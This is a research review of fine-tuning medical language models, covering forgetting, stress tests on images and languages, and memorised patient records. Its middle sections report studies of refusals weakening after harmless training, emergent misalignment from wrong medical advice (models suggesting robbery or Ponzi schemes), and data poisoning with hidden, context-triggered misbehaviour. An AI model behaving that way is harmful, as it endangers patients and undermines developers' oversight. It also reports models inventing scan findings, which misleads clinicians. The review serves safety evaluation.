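Fine-tuning may be most useful for teaching a model how to treat the documents it receives. In the experiment with invented outdated advice on HIV and diabetes, retrieval alone raised the rate at which an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 endorsed two contradictory recommendations from 45% to 70%. Direct preference optimisation alone, which trains on a preferred and a rejected answer, reduced the rate only to 43%, while combining the two methods reduced it to 26%. The search library contained exactly the recommendations on which the test was based, so a working hospital system would probably gain less.

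On this evidence, retrieval is safer than fine-tuning for a single revised guideline. A hospital can replace the document on the day of the revision, and if the new document causes errors, removing it restores the model's earlier behaviour. Fine-tuning requires another round of training at each revision, and each round risks damaging the rest of the model's knowledge.

### Diseases that appear after training

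Direct tests on outbreaks, or on diseases first described after a model's training cutoff, are hard to find. Most experiments on new medical knowledge use revised guidelines, where the model's training already covered the disease, the drugs and the usual patients. A model learning about a new disease would have much less related knowledge to build on, though it would also have no old advice to unlearn.

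The closest comparison to a new disease is the set of invented people in *FineTuneBench*. GPT-4o mini learned their ages, weights and occupations almost perfectly and correctly answered 89% of reworded questions about them. But it did no better than before training on questions that compared two of them, such as which was heavier. A model fine-tuned on a new virus might likewise state the incubation period correctly but fail to use it to distinguish the infection from influenza. Most descriptions also start with the disease and list its symptoms, but patients arrive with symptoms, so the model would have to use the facts in reverse.

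Guidance changes quickly in an outbreak, as infection-control rules did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A fine-tuned model could be out of date before its developers had finished testing it. A retrieval system would be easier to keep current, but it would help with an undiagnosed patient only if its search linked the patient's symptoms to a document about a disease that neither the doctor nor the model had considered.

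## Experiments on what fine-tuning damages

Fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour as well as its factual knowledge. A model uses largely the same weights to summarise a letter, follow an instruction and refuse to help with a poisoning, so training it on a narrow set of cases can change how it does all three.

The loss covers only the training examples, so training can lower it while making the model worse at something else. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights), the change in the loss on another task is approximately

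$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{other}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{train}}$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of each loss, as in Je and Raffel's method. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and performance on the other task improves, as when training Lang1 on readmission improved its other predictions. If they point in opposing directions, performance on the other task gets worse, and the developer cannot see this from the training loss.

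### Forgetting

Medical training doesn't always cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities. MedGemma lost at most about seven points on general tests. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports no catastrophic forgetting after continued pretraining on clinical text. The adapted models kept their earlier abilities on German tests of general knowledge, science, arithmetic and everyday reasoning, and in several cases improved slightly.

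Findings on long documents are more worrying. *Fine-tuning medical language models for enhanced long-contextual understanding and domain expertise* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six medical models and five general-purpose ones on an open-book exam in Chinese. Each prompt included the facts needed to answer the question, and the model had to reply with only the correct option. The general-purpose models scored 38% to 76%, and the medical models 5% to 35%.

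Medical training can't account for all of that gap. Several of the general-purpose models were much larger, and the researchers didn't compare any medical model with its own base. They also marked an answer wrong if it contained an explanation, and the lowest scorer, HuatuoGPT-II, often discussed every option before choosing. The sample prompt in the paper is only a few hundred words long, so the exam may have measured how well models followed the answer format more than how well they understood long documents. OpenBioLLM-70B scored 29 points below its own base model on long patient records, which is better evidence that medical training can do damage.

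The usual remedy is to train on general data as well, so that the loss also covers some of the other tasks. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the six medical models on general instructions, four of them gained 5 to 13.5 points on the exam, one barely changed and one lost 4.8 points. They also fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen1.5 on different mixtures of general and medical data. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.0% with nine parts general data to one part medical, and 59.7% with the proportions reversed. An equal mixture scored 0.7 to 2.5 points below the most general one, depending on the model's size, and the researchers recommend it as a compromise.

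Mixing general examples into the medical training data increases computing time. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), only 17% of the training examples were medical, so the model trained on nearly five general examples for each medical one. *Doctor Sun* (2025), on a bilingual medical model, describes a schedule that needs less computing. The developers trained the model first on about 300,000 medical examples, then on 250,000 examples, of which four fifths were general. The second stage still nearly doubled the total number of examples.

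Merging avoids most of the extra training. In its simplest form, the developer averages the weights of a clinical model and a general-purpose one:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{clinical}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{general}}$$

*Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) reports that merging GatorTronLlama with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preserved GatorTronLlama's clinical skill and restored much of its ability to follow instructions. With only 64 training examples, merged models matched fully fine-tuned ones on some clinical writing tasks. Merging requires two models with the same architecture. The developer also has to test different values of $\alpha$, which sets the mix of the two models, because too much of either could weaken the other's abilities.

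LoRA limits how the weights can change, but it doesn't prevent forgetting. Even at the lowest rank, it made Llama 3.1 lose hundreds of facts that it had reliably recalled before. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) tested a modified version of LoRA on a vision-language model, training it first on one medical dataset and then on pathology questions. After 15 passes through the pathology questions, accuracy on the first dataset had fallen by 5%, less than with ordinary LoRA. This shows that the method can reduce forgetting of one medical task during training on another, but not that it protects general abilities.

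### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when every example is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They used five ordinary datasets: two of general instructions, one of coding instructions, one of school mathematics problems and the MedQA exam questions. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and used two language models to judge the answers.

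The table shows the share of harmful requests with which two of the models complied. The ranges cover different datasets and repeated training runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA on MedQA or mathematics | LoRA on general or coding instructions | Full fine-tuning on the same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 3.1% | 1.4–3.8% | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% |

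Llama refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning, but after training on 1,600 general instructions, it began its answer with a plan. Training on MedQA did far less harm, and compliance with harmful requests did not rise by ten points or more in any of the 24 versions trained on it. This is reassuring for exam-style training, but a hospital assistant usually learns from varied requests with written answers, which are more like the general instructions.

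After fine-tuning, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions (AUROC of at least 99.87%). At the last position before the answer, the activity for harmful requests had shifted towards that for harmless ones, and in versions with weaker refusals the classifier missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. Like a stored fact that a model fails to recall, the distinction was still present but had less effect on the answer. A repair may therefore only need to restore that effect.

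Direct evidence from medical models is mixed. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,100 dangerous medical requests, many phrased as plausible clinical or educational questions about subjects such as covert poisoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while UltraMedical, a medical model from the same Llama family, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%. OpenBioLLM-8B reached 61.8%, but it started from the plain Llama 3, which had no refusal training. UltraMedical may also have started from a model without refusal training. Another medical model, whose name indicates that it started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, or about 53 requests compared with 18 for the original.

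*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports the opposite result for UltraMedical, which was consistently safer than its general-purpose counterpart when controlling a simulated care robot. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their general-purpose counterparts, and the effect on MedGemma depended on its size. A medical model's safety evidently depends on its starting model, its training data and the kind of request, so developers have to test each new version.

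LoRA weakened refusals less than full fine-tuning did, but still a great deal. Stopping early would have helped only partly. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first eighth of the training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a method that protects the internal patterns behind refusals during training. It preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA while keeping competitive scores on school mathematics. In the same experiment, mathematics training substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1. Cao and colleagues did not find this, so the training settings must matter as well as the data.

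A hospital can also put a separate filter around the model. Li and colleagues found that such filters stopped some unsafe answers but often blocked requests without giving the safe advice or referral a patient might need.

### Bad medical advice and harmful answers elsewhere

Wrong training examples can affect a model's behavior well beyond the subject they cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they named emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, then produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice.

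Turner and colleagues induced misalignment with a very small change to the weights, a rank-1 LoRA update to a single layer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises Turner and colleagues' main result as showing that models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent. In these experiments, another language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which is roughly how far the answer respects human interests. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

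Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether broad misalignment came from wrong content or from further training itself. They generated 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers. They did the same for other subjects, such as law and car maintenance. Correct advice caused no broad misalignment, but both kinds of wrong advice did, with subtly wrong advice causing slightly more on average. When a user needed money quickly, a version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting.

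To find out why, the researchers divided GPT-4o's internal activity into interpretable features. Training on wrong answers strengthened one feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the damaged models suppressed them. A plausible explanation is that pretraining taught the model to imitate many kinds of character, and that moving towards a harmful one was an easy way to make bad advice more probable.

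Larger models seem more vulnerable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of very different sizes, with up to 671 billion weights, on reckless medical advice. All 12 became significantly more misaligned, and the effect grew strongly with size (correlation 0.90). Fine-tuning on insecure code had significantly increased misalignment in only 28% of training runs. The misalignment test included prompts about harm and human safety, so part of it was close to the subject of the medical training data. But seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions, which is harder to explain by that similarity.

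### How much bad data it takes

In OpenAI's experiment with subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the training answers were wrong. With 5% wrong answers, the misalignment score was still zero, but the harmful-character feature had already strengthened. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also mixed right and wrong health answers to fine-tune GPT-4o, and put the turning point at about half wrong. Their paper is unreliable for smaller amounts, because it calls the effect of 10–25% wrong data insignificant in one place and dramatic in others.

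Other experiments mixed bad medical advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports negligible broad misalignment in two models with 8 and 9 billion weights. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, used a similar mixture on the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and found that 28.5% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Adding general data therefore does not reliably prevent misalignment. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean examples closely resembling deliberately poisoned ones can strengthen a hidden behaviour that the poisoned examples barely produced on their own.

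In these studies, language models generated most of the bad advice on request. The results are therefore more relevant to a developer who trains on another model's answers without checking them, or whose data someone has tampered with, than to one who trains on hospital records. Hospital records also contain errors, but the studies don't show that ordinary mistakes in notes would make a model malicious.

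### Correcting bad data and repairing the model

Epifano found that correcting bad examples worked much better than deleting them. He chose a random share of the 6,849 bad answers and either deleted them or had another model rewrite them correctly. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after each change. It was 28.5% when he left the data alone.

| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Corrected |
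|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, since Epifano trained each version only three times. Correction is also fairly cheap. Asking a language model to find the most harmful answers cost a few dollars and worked better than a method that took about 12 hours on a high-end processor. But another model rated 14 of 1,712 corrected answers as still containing clearly bad advice.

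A developer may discover the bad data only after training. Epifano continued training the damaged model on 1,712 corrected answers, and its misalignment rate fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions worked equally well, while the same number of ordinary chat examples reduced the rate only to 14.9%. The quality of the model's medical advice did not fully recover, remaining 10.5 points below the original model's score of 85.5 out of 100.

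The versions that Epifano tested differed by more than 50 points in the quality of their written advice, but all of them scored within one point of the original model on MedQA and related exams. A hospital that checked only exam scores could not have told the damaged model from the repaired one.

OpenAI's researchers also found misalignment easy to repair. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it in a GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned such quick recoveries. In their experiments, mainly on financial advice, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared when they made the lengths similar. This objection applies less to Epifano's result, because his corrections were close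 in length to the original answers.

A repaired model may also behave well only on the standard test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, the rate was below 0.4% on the standard questions and 22.3% when the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code. For a model first trained on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 good examples reduced the rate under the code-like prompt to 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. None of these tests used medical data. Still, a hospital that finds bad examples from one specialty in its training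 data should test the repaired model with prompts from that specialty as well as general ones.

Stopping training early or lowering the learning rate helps in some cases. With insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein's models had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared at about 39%, and no model could learn 90% of the task without it. Schreiber and Goldstein also cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment from insecure code and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But the tasks in these experiments were themselves harmful, so a developer who used a low learning rate to limit the side effects of bad medical data would still get a model that gave bad medical advice.

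### Memorised patient records

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce its training text. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of a training document and compared their continuation with the original. They counted a document as memorised if the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens. After continued pretraining, models met this threshold for about 10% to 20% of documents in selected medical collections.

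The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 and a medical version of it to make diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System. Diagnostic accuracy improved, but the models also reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information (identifying details covered by US privacy rules). The researchers read 200 outputs themselves and found 98 more cases of potentially sensitive information, such as family relationships and stigmatising diagnoses.

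Those figures don't mean that any user could extract thousands of patients' details, because the method requires part of the original record and several items may come from one patient. Some matching passages are harmless, such as standard disclaimers, and memorising a guideline accurately may make a model more useful. But a former employee or a relative could plausibly know the opening of a record, and longer openings made memorisation more likely.

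Changing how randomly the models chose their words had little effect on memorisation, and up to 87% of the text memorised in continued pretraining remained after fine-tuning on a new medical task. Removing names, dates and record numbers before training is a more direct protection, though it would miss many of the sensitive details in those 98 cases. Differentially private training goes further by limiting each record's influence on the weights and adding random noise. It usually takes more computing time and reduces accuracy, and the drop in accuracy tends to be greatest for rare conditions, where a model has few records to learn from. A hospital that trains on unaltered notes should therefore protect the model's weights as carefully as the notes.

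### Small open models and frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models because researchers can retrain them freely and inspect their weights. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the largest frontier model available for fine-tuning through OpenAI's public service in mid-2026 was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Evidence about newer frontier models is therefore indirect, and it differs for each kind of damage.

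The evidence that fine-tuning damage carries over to frontier models is strongest for emergent misalignment, which occurred in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and was more severe in larger open models. Li and colleagues at Yale found that memorisation also increased with model size. The loss of refusals may decrease with size. After LoRA training on instructions, the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 complied with 23% to 34% of harmful requests and the 32-billion-weight version with 13% to 22%, but this is only one family of models. The forgetting experiments on mixing and merging used models with at most 14 billion weights, which is too narrow a range to predict how much a frontier model would forget.

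The risks also apply to closed models fine-tuned through a provider's service, but the remedies are harder to use there. Merging and any method that protects internal patterns during training require access to the model's weights. Early stopping requires saved copies from partway through training, which OpenAI's service didn't provide when Schreiber and Goldstein tested it. A hospital using such a service can mainly control the training examples, the learning rate and the tests it runs afterwards.

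## Stress tests with altered questions, images and patient groups

A hospital that tests a newly fine-tuned model usually asks each question once, in one form. The score doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer if the question were reworded, or whether it used an accompanying image, such as an X-ray. In stress tests, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the answer options, or remove something that should, such as the image, and see whether the answer changes. They can also test the model on cases from another hospital, scanner or language, where the same illness should still get the same diagnosis.

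Stress tests show that a failure can happen, but not how often it will happen in practice. If a hospital's software always sends the model the same wording, the model may never receive the wording that caused a failure in a test.

### One image, six wordings

In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared two medical vision-language models with general-purpose counterparts: MedGemma with Gemma 3 (4 billion weights each), and LLaVA-Med with LLaVA (7 billion each). The LLaVA models share a language model but are less well matched because they come from different versions, so medical training may not explain every difference between them.

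The models had to recognise a brain tumour on an MRI scan, pneumonia on a chest X-ray, melanoma in a magnified photograph of the skin, and invasive breast cancer in a patch of tissue. Each task had 100 images, half of them showing the disease. The researchers worded the question about each image in six ways. In two, they offered a choice between disease and no disease, in opposite orders. In another two, they asked whether the image was normal or abnormal. In the last two, they asked directly whether the disease was present, once with a list of signs to look for. They used each wording with and without an instruction to answer in one word, which produced 19,200 responses. GPT-5.1 classified each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal.

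The table gives the average share of correct answers over the six wordings when the models had to answer in one word.

| Task | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 60% | 79% | 69% | 58% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 70% | 56% | 50% |
| Melanoma | 32% | 58% | 50% | 49% |
| Breast cancer | 41% | 51% | 51% | 51% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and Gemma 3 often scored below that because it refused to answer 6% to 37% of the questions, depending on the task. It got about 59% of the pneumonia questions it did answer right, so MedGemma's real lead there is closer to 11 points than 25. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical training gave no consistent benefit. MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 on three of the four tasks, but on breast tissue it was no better than guessing, despite its training on millions of tissue patches.

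MedGemma's accuracy at identifying pneumonia on X-rays depended on the order of the answer options. It was about 56% with "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" and about 75% with the order reversed. The F1 scores, 21% and 67%, imply that the model found 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases with the first order and 25 with the second, with no false alarms in either. The X-rays were the same, so the order must have changed how readily the model answered "pneumonia".

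This swing appeared only when the researchers told MedGemma to answer in one word. Without that instruction, it scored 63% with one order and 62% with the other. But when they asked directly whether the image showed pneumonia and let it answer freely, it refused to answer for all 100 X-rays.

LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% on pneumonia with all six wordings because, for each wording, it gave the same answer for every X-ray. With the two wordings that offered two options, it always chose "no pneumonia", and with the other four it always reported disease. McLaughlin and colleagues call this prediction collapse. F1 can hide it, because a model that always reports disease in this test finds every case (100% recall) and is right half the time (50% precision), which gives an F1 of 67%, the same as MedGemma's with the better order. In a clinic where 5% of patients have pneumonia, LLaVA-Med's accuracy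 would be 95% with the two-option wordings and 5% with the others.

### Knowledge that the answers don't show

A model may answer wrongly because it can't recognise the disease, or because something about the question keeps it from reporting what it recognises. To separate these causes, McLaughlin and colleagues prompted each model to describe the image in detail for a physician. GPT-5.1 then judged from the description alone whether the disease was present. If its judgements were reliable, the first model must have picked up the necessary information from the image.

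Gemma 3's F1 rose from 42% to 65% on melanoma and from 54% to 65% on pneumonia. The researchers interpret this as a partial recovery of hidden diagnostic information. Two facts weaken this evidence: always answering "yes" would have scored 67%, and GPT-5.1 never refused to answer, whereas Gemma 3 often had. MedGemma's F1 on pneumonia rose from 59% to 64%, but its accuracy stayed at 70%. Diagnoses for breast tissue were still close to guessing. Most of the missing knowledge was therefore either absent from the models or something they could not put into a description.

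Researchers can avoid the second possibility by looking at a model's internal activity instead of its text. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) gave vision-language models an image, a question and a set of answer options, and recorded the activity $h$ at the last token of the prompt in each layer. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, which gives each option $k$ a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

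and picks the highest. The probe learned the numbers $w_k$ and $b_k$ from up to 1,000 labelled questions, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. If so simple a classifier can find the answer, the information must be present in $h$ in an easily readable form.

On three sets of questions about medical images, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 answered 57% correctly when prompted, while the probe got 79% right using the model's internal activity. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 69% when prompted and 82% with the probe. The smaller model was therefore 12 points behind when prompted but less than 3 points behind with the probe.

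Part of the probe's advantage comes from its labelled examples, from which it could learn the usual answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this by replacing every image with a black one and retraining the probe. On the SLAKE collection, the probe for Llama 3.2 scored 82% with the real images and 67% with black ones. The prompted model scored 70% with the real images. So only about 15 points of the probe's score depended on the images.

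The researchers also fine-tuned two models on the full training sets, so the models learned from at least as many labelled examples as the probe did. The probe still beat their written answers by 5 points on SLAKE and 11 on another collection, VQA-RAD. On PathVQA, which covers pathology, fine-tuning brought the written answers level with the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore close some of the gap between what a model represents and what it answers.

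Medical training didn't reliably add to this readable information. The probe did better on the medical model in eight of 14 matched pairs and on the base model in the other six. It scored 4.9 points lower on MedGemma with 4 billion weights than on Gemma 3. The largest gain, 11.3 points, was for MediX-R1, a small model, but its developers had trained it on the same three collections. A probe can show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

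### Missing images and changed options

The black-image test shows how well models can answer from a question's text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft removed the images from journal case questions and tested leading models of the time. On *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.0% to 65.0%. On *JAMA* cases, GPT-5's score fell by less than four points. Many of those cases describe the patient in enough detail that a doctor might not need the image, so a high score without it isn't necessarily suspicious.

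The researchers therefore chose 175 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text, such as "What is the diagnosis?" with no description. They also changed the answer options. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy, with five options per question.

| Change to the options | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
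| New order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with unrelated ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 should have scored about 20%, but it scored 18 points higher. This gain disappeared when the wrong options came from unrelated questions, so it must have depended on the original combination of options. The model may have memorised some of these public questions, or learned which diagnoses examiners usually list together. The changes from reordering are small, about ten questions or fewer, and could be partly chance.

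GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing was the best response any of the models gave, but a ranking by accuracy would put GPT-4o last.

For another 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched an originally wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The new images may have been harder to read, and both models still chose the answer that matched them about half the time. But a model that had learned to associate a question with its usual answer would make the same kind of mistake with an unusual patient.

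Newer models also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six question sets, three of them medical, and found that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. Guessing explains part of this. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images on the MedXpertQA image questions, which have five options, so random guessing would score 20%, or 31% of the model's accuracy. Not all the paper's figures support so high an average. In a later experiment, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA questions without images, about half its score with them.

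Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image. GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on the remaining questions, about a quarter of MedXpertQA. The filter also removed easy questions and questions a model had guessed correctly, so the drop doesn't directly measure how much the original score was inflated.

Their most important result for fine-tuning came from Qwen2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights that can't process images. They fine-tuned it on more than 570,000 questions from ReXVQA, a collection about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same collection, it did better than every frontier model they compared it with, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. A hospital could therefore fine-tune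 a vision-language model on such a collection and see it score higher than its radiologists, even if the model had learned nothing about X-rays. Fine-tuning a text-only model on the same questions would show whether they can be answered without the images.

The frontier models also described images they had not been given. When Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about missing images, in medicine and other subjects, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's invented medical findings were skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. The harm in practice depends on how often images go missing. If one upload in 1,000 fails and the model invents a reading in 60% of those cases, about 6 patients in 10,000 get a report on a scan the model never received. A simple software check that an image has arrived would prevent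 most of these false reports.

Models can infer a lot from answer options, even in questions without images. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.6% on Persian medical exam questions when it saw only the four options and not the question. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) hid the options instead and asked 12 models to write their own answers to 2,576 exam questions. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna still scored highest, but its accuracy also fell sharply. Some of the drop is probably unfair to the models, since a question that asks which of several drugs to give may have more than one good answer once the options are gone. The lower figure is still closer to what a doctor would experience, because patients don't come with a list of possible answers.

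The two sizes of MedGemma had the largest drops, 40.0 and 37.6 points, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical models rely more on the options. This is doubtful because they used MedGemma through an outside hosting service, which may have been running a different model. The version with 4 billion weights scored 85.6% on MedQA there, compared with 64.4% in Google's own report. The smaller MedGemma's drop was also close to average on MedBullets, a newer set of questions.

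Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for memorised questions by showing the models only the options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. When the options were hidden, the models scored 14.5 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, though such questions may also be easier. In the ordinary exam, most of each model's correct answers were to questions it couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation doesn't explain most of the models' scores.

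### Other hospitals, scanners and patient groups

Lang1's predictions from hospital notes carried over well from New York to Boston, but models that use images can also be affected by differences in equipment. McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which COVID-19 classifiers relied on scanner artefacts instead of signs of disease, and a 2019 study in which harmless skin markings caused errors in a melanoma classifier. Both studies tested older, specialised image classifiers. Fine-tuning a vision-language model on one hospital's images could teach it the same shortcuts, but tests of adapted models that change only the scanner are hard to find.

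An average can also hide a failure in one group of patients. Suppose a model is right about 92% of 900 patients from the majority group and 60% of 100 patients from a minority. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 92\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 88.8\%$$

which would look acceptable to a hospital that didn't separate the two. A 2020 study cited by McLaughlin and colleagues found clinically important failures of this kind in medical imaging. Random rewording of questions wouldn't reveal them. The hospital needs enough labelled cases from each group, which is hardest for the groups that the training data already underrepresent.

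### Languages and regions

Language is the best-studied difference between patient populations. The accuracy gap between English and other widely used European languages is modest, and larger models may not have one. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) tested models on medical exam questions with human-checked translations. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 62.7% in English, 49.0% in Italian and 47.9% in Spanish. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored about 80% in English and 82% in Italian and Spanish.

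Ferrazzi and colleagues then fine-tuned the small Llama on worked solutions in all three languages, which another model had written using Wikipedia's medical articles. Its Italian score rose to 58.0% and its English score to 65.4%, which halved the gap between them. But on a translated version of MedQA, English improved more than Italian, and the gap grew from about 15 to 18 points. Fine-tuning in several languages can therefore improve scores in every language without narrowing the gap between them.

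African languages are much harder, and a larger model may not help as much. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared sizes of Qwen2.5 on general questions. Accuracy rose from 55% with 1.5 billion parameters to 82% with 32 billion in English, but only from 30% to 39% in African languages.

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared answers to clinical questions in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. Five models small enough to run locally gave harmful answers in 5% of English cases and 38% of Hausa cases. Medical fine-tuning gave no benefit, and the small MedGemma timed out on most of the Hausa prompts. Some models answered in the wrong African language. The one frontier model tested gave no harmful answers in either language, so a clinic that must keep its data on its own computers faces a much greater risk than one that can use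 a commercial service.

Fine-tuning on the languages concerned can recover much of the loss. In *CURE-MED*, Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 on medical questions in 13 languages. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version and for GPT-5 mini, which they tested without further training.

| Language | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
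| French | 67.9% | 77.9% | 93.6% |
| Spanish | 62.9% | 72.4% | 94.3% |
| Hausa | 5.1% | 43.0% | 89.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.0% | 40.9% | 57.0% |
| Swahili | 0.0% | 35.7% | 86.4% |
| Amharic | 1.0% | 17.1% | 41.9% |

The gap between French and the average of the four African languages shrank from 66 points to 44. A model that answers most Swahili questions incorrectly is still unusable, but the training method matters as much as the final score. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on multilingual examples raised average accuracy across the 13 languages only from 29.6% to 30.1%. Accuracy reached 50.0% when the training examples contained reasoning mainly in English, with some words from the patient's language, and a final answer in that language. Reinforcement learning, starting with the languages in which the model performed best, raised it to 54.4%. The model probably had much of the medical knowledge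 already but could use it only through English.

The starting scores may be artificially low because Onyame and colleagues discarded questions that three small models, including this same Qwen2.5, all answered correctly. They had GPT-4o write separate questions in each language, so some differences between languages may come from the questions, although physicians, medical and nursing students, and native speakers checked them. GPT-4o also judged the answers.

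Stronger models have reduced the problem more in some languages than in others. GPT-5 mini did nearly as well in Hausa as in French, but it got more than half of the Amharic questions wrong and answered in Amharic only a quarter of the time. *HealMed* (2026) reports smaller differences. For five commercial models, average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu was 1.9 to 5.5 points lower than in six more widely used languages. Medical models weren't reliably more stable than general-purpose ones.

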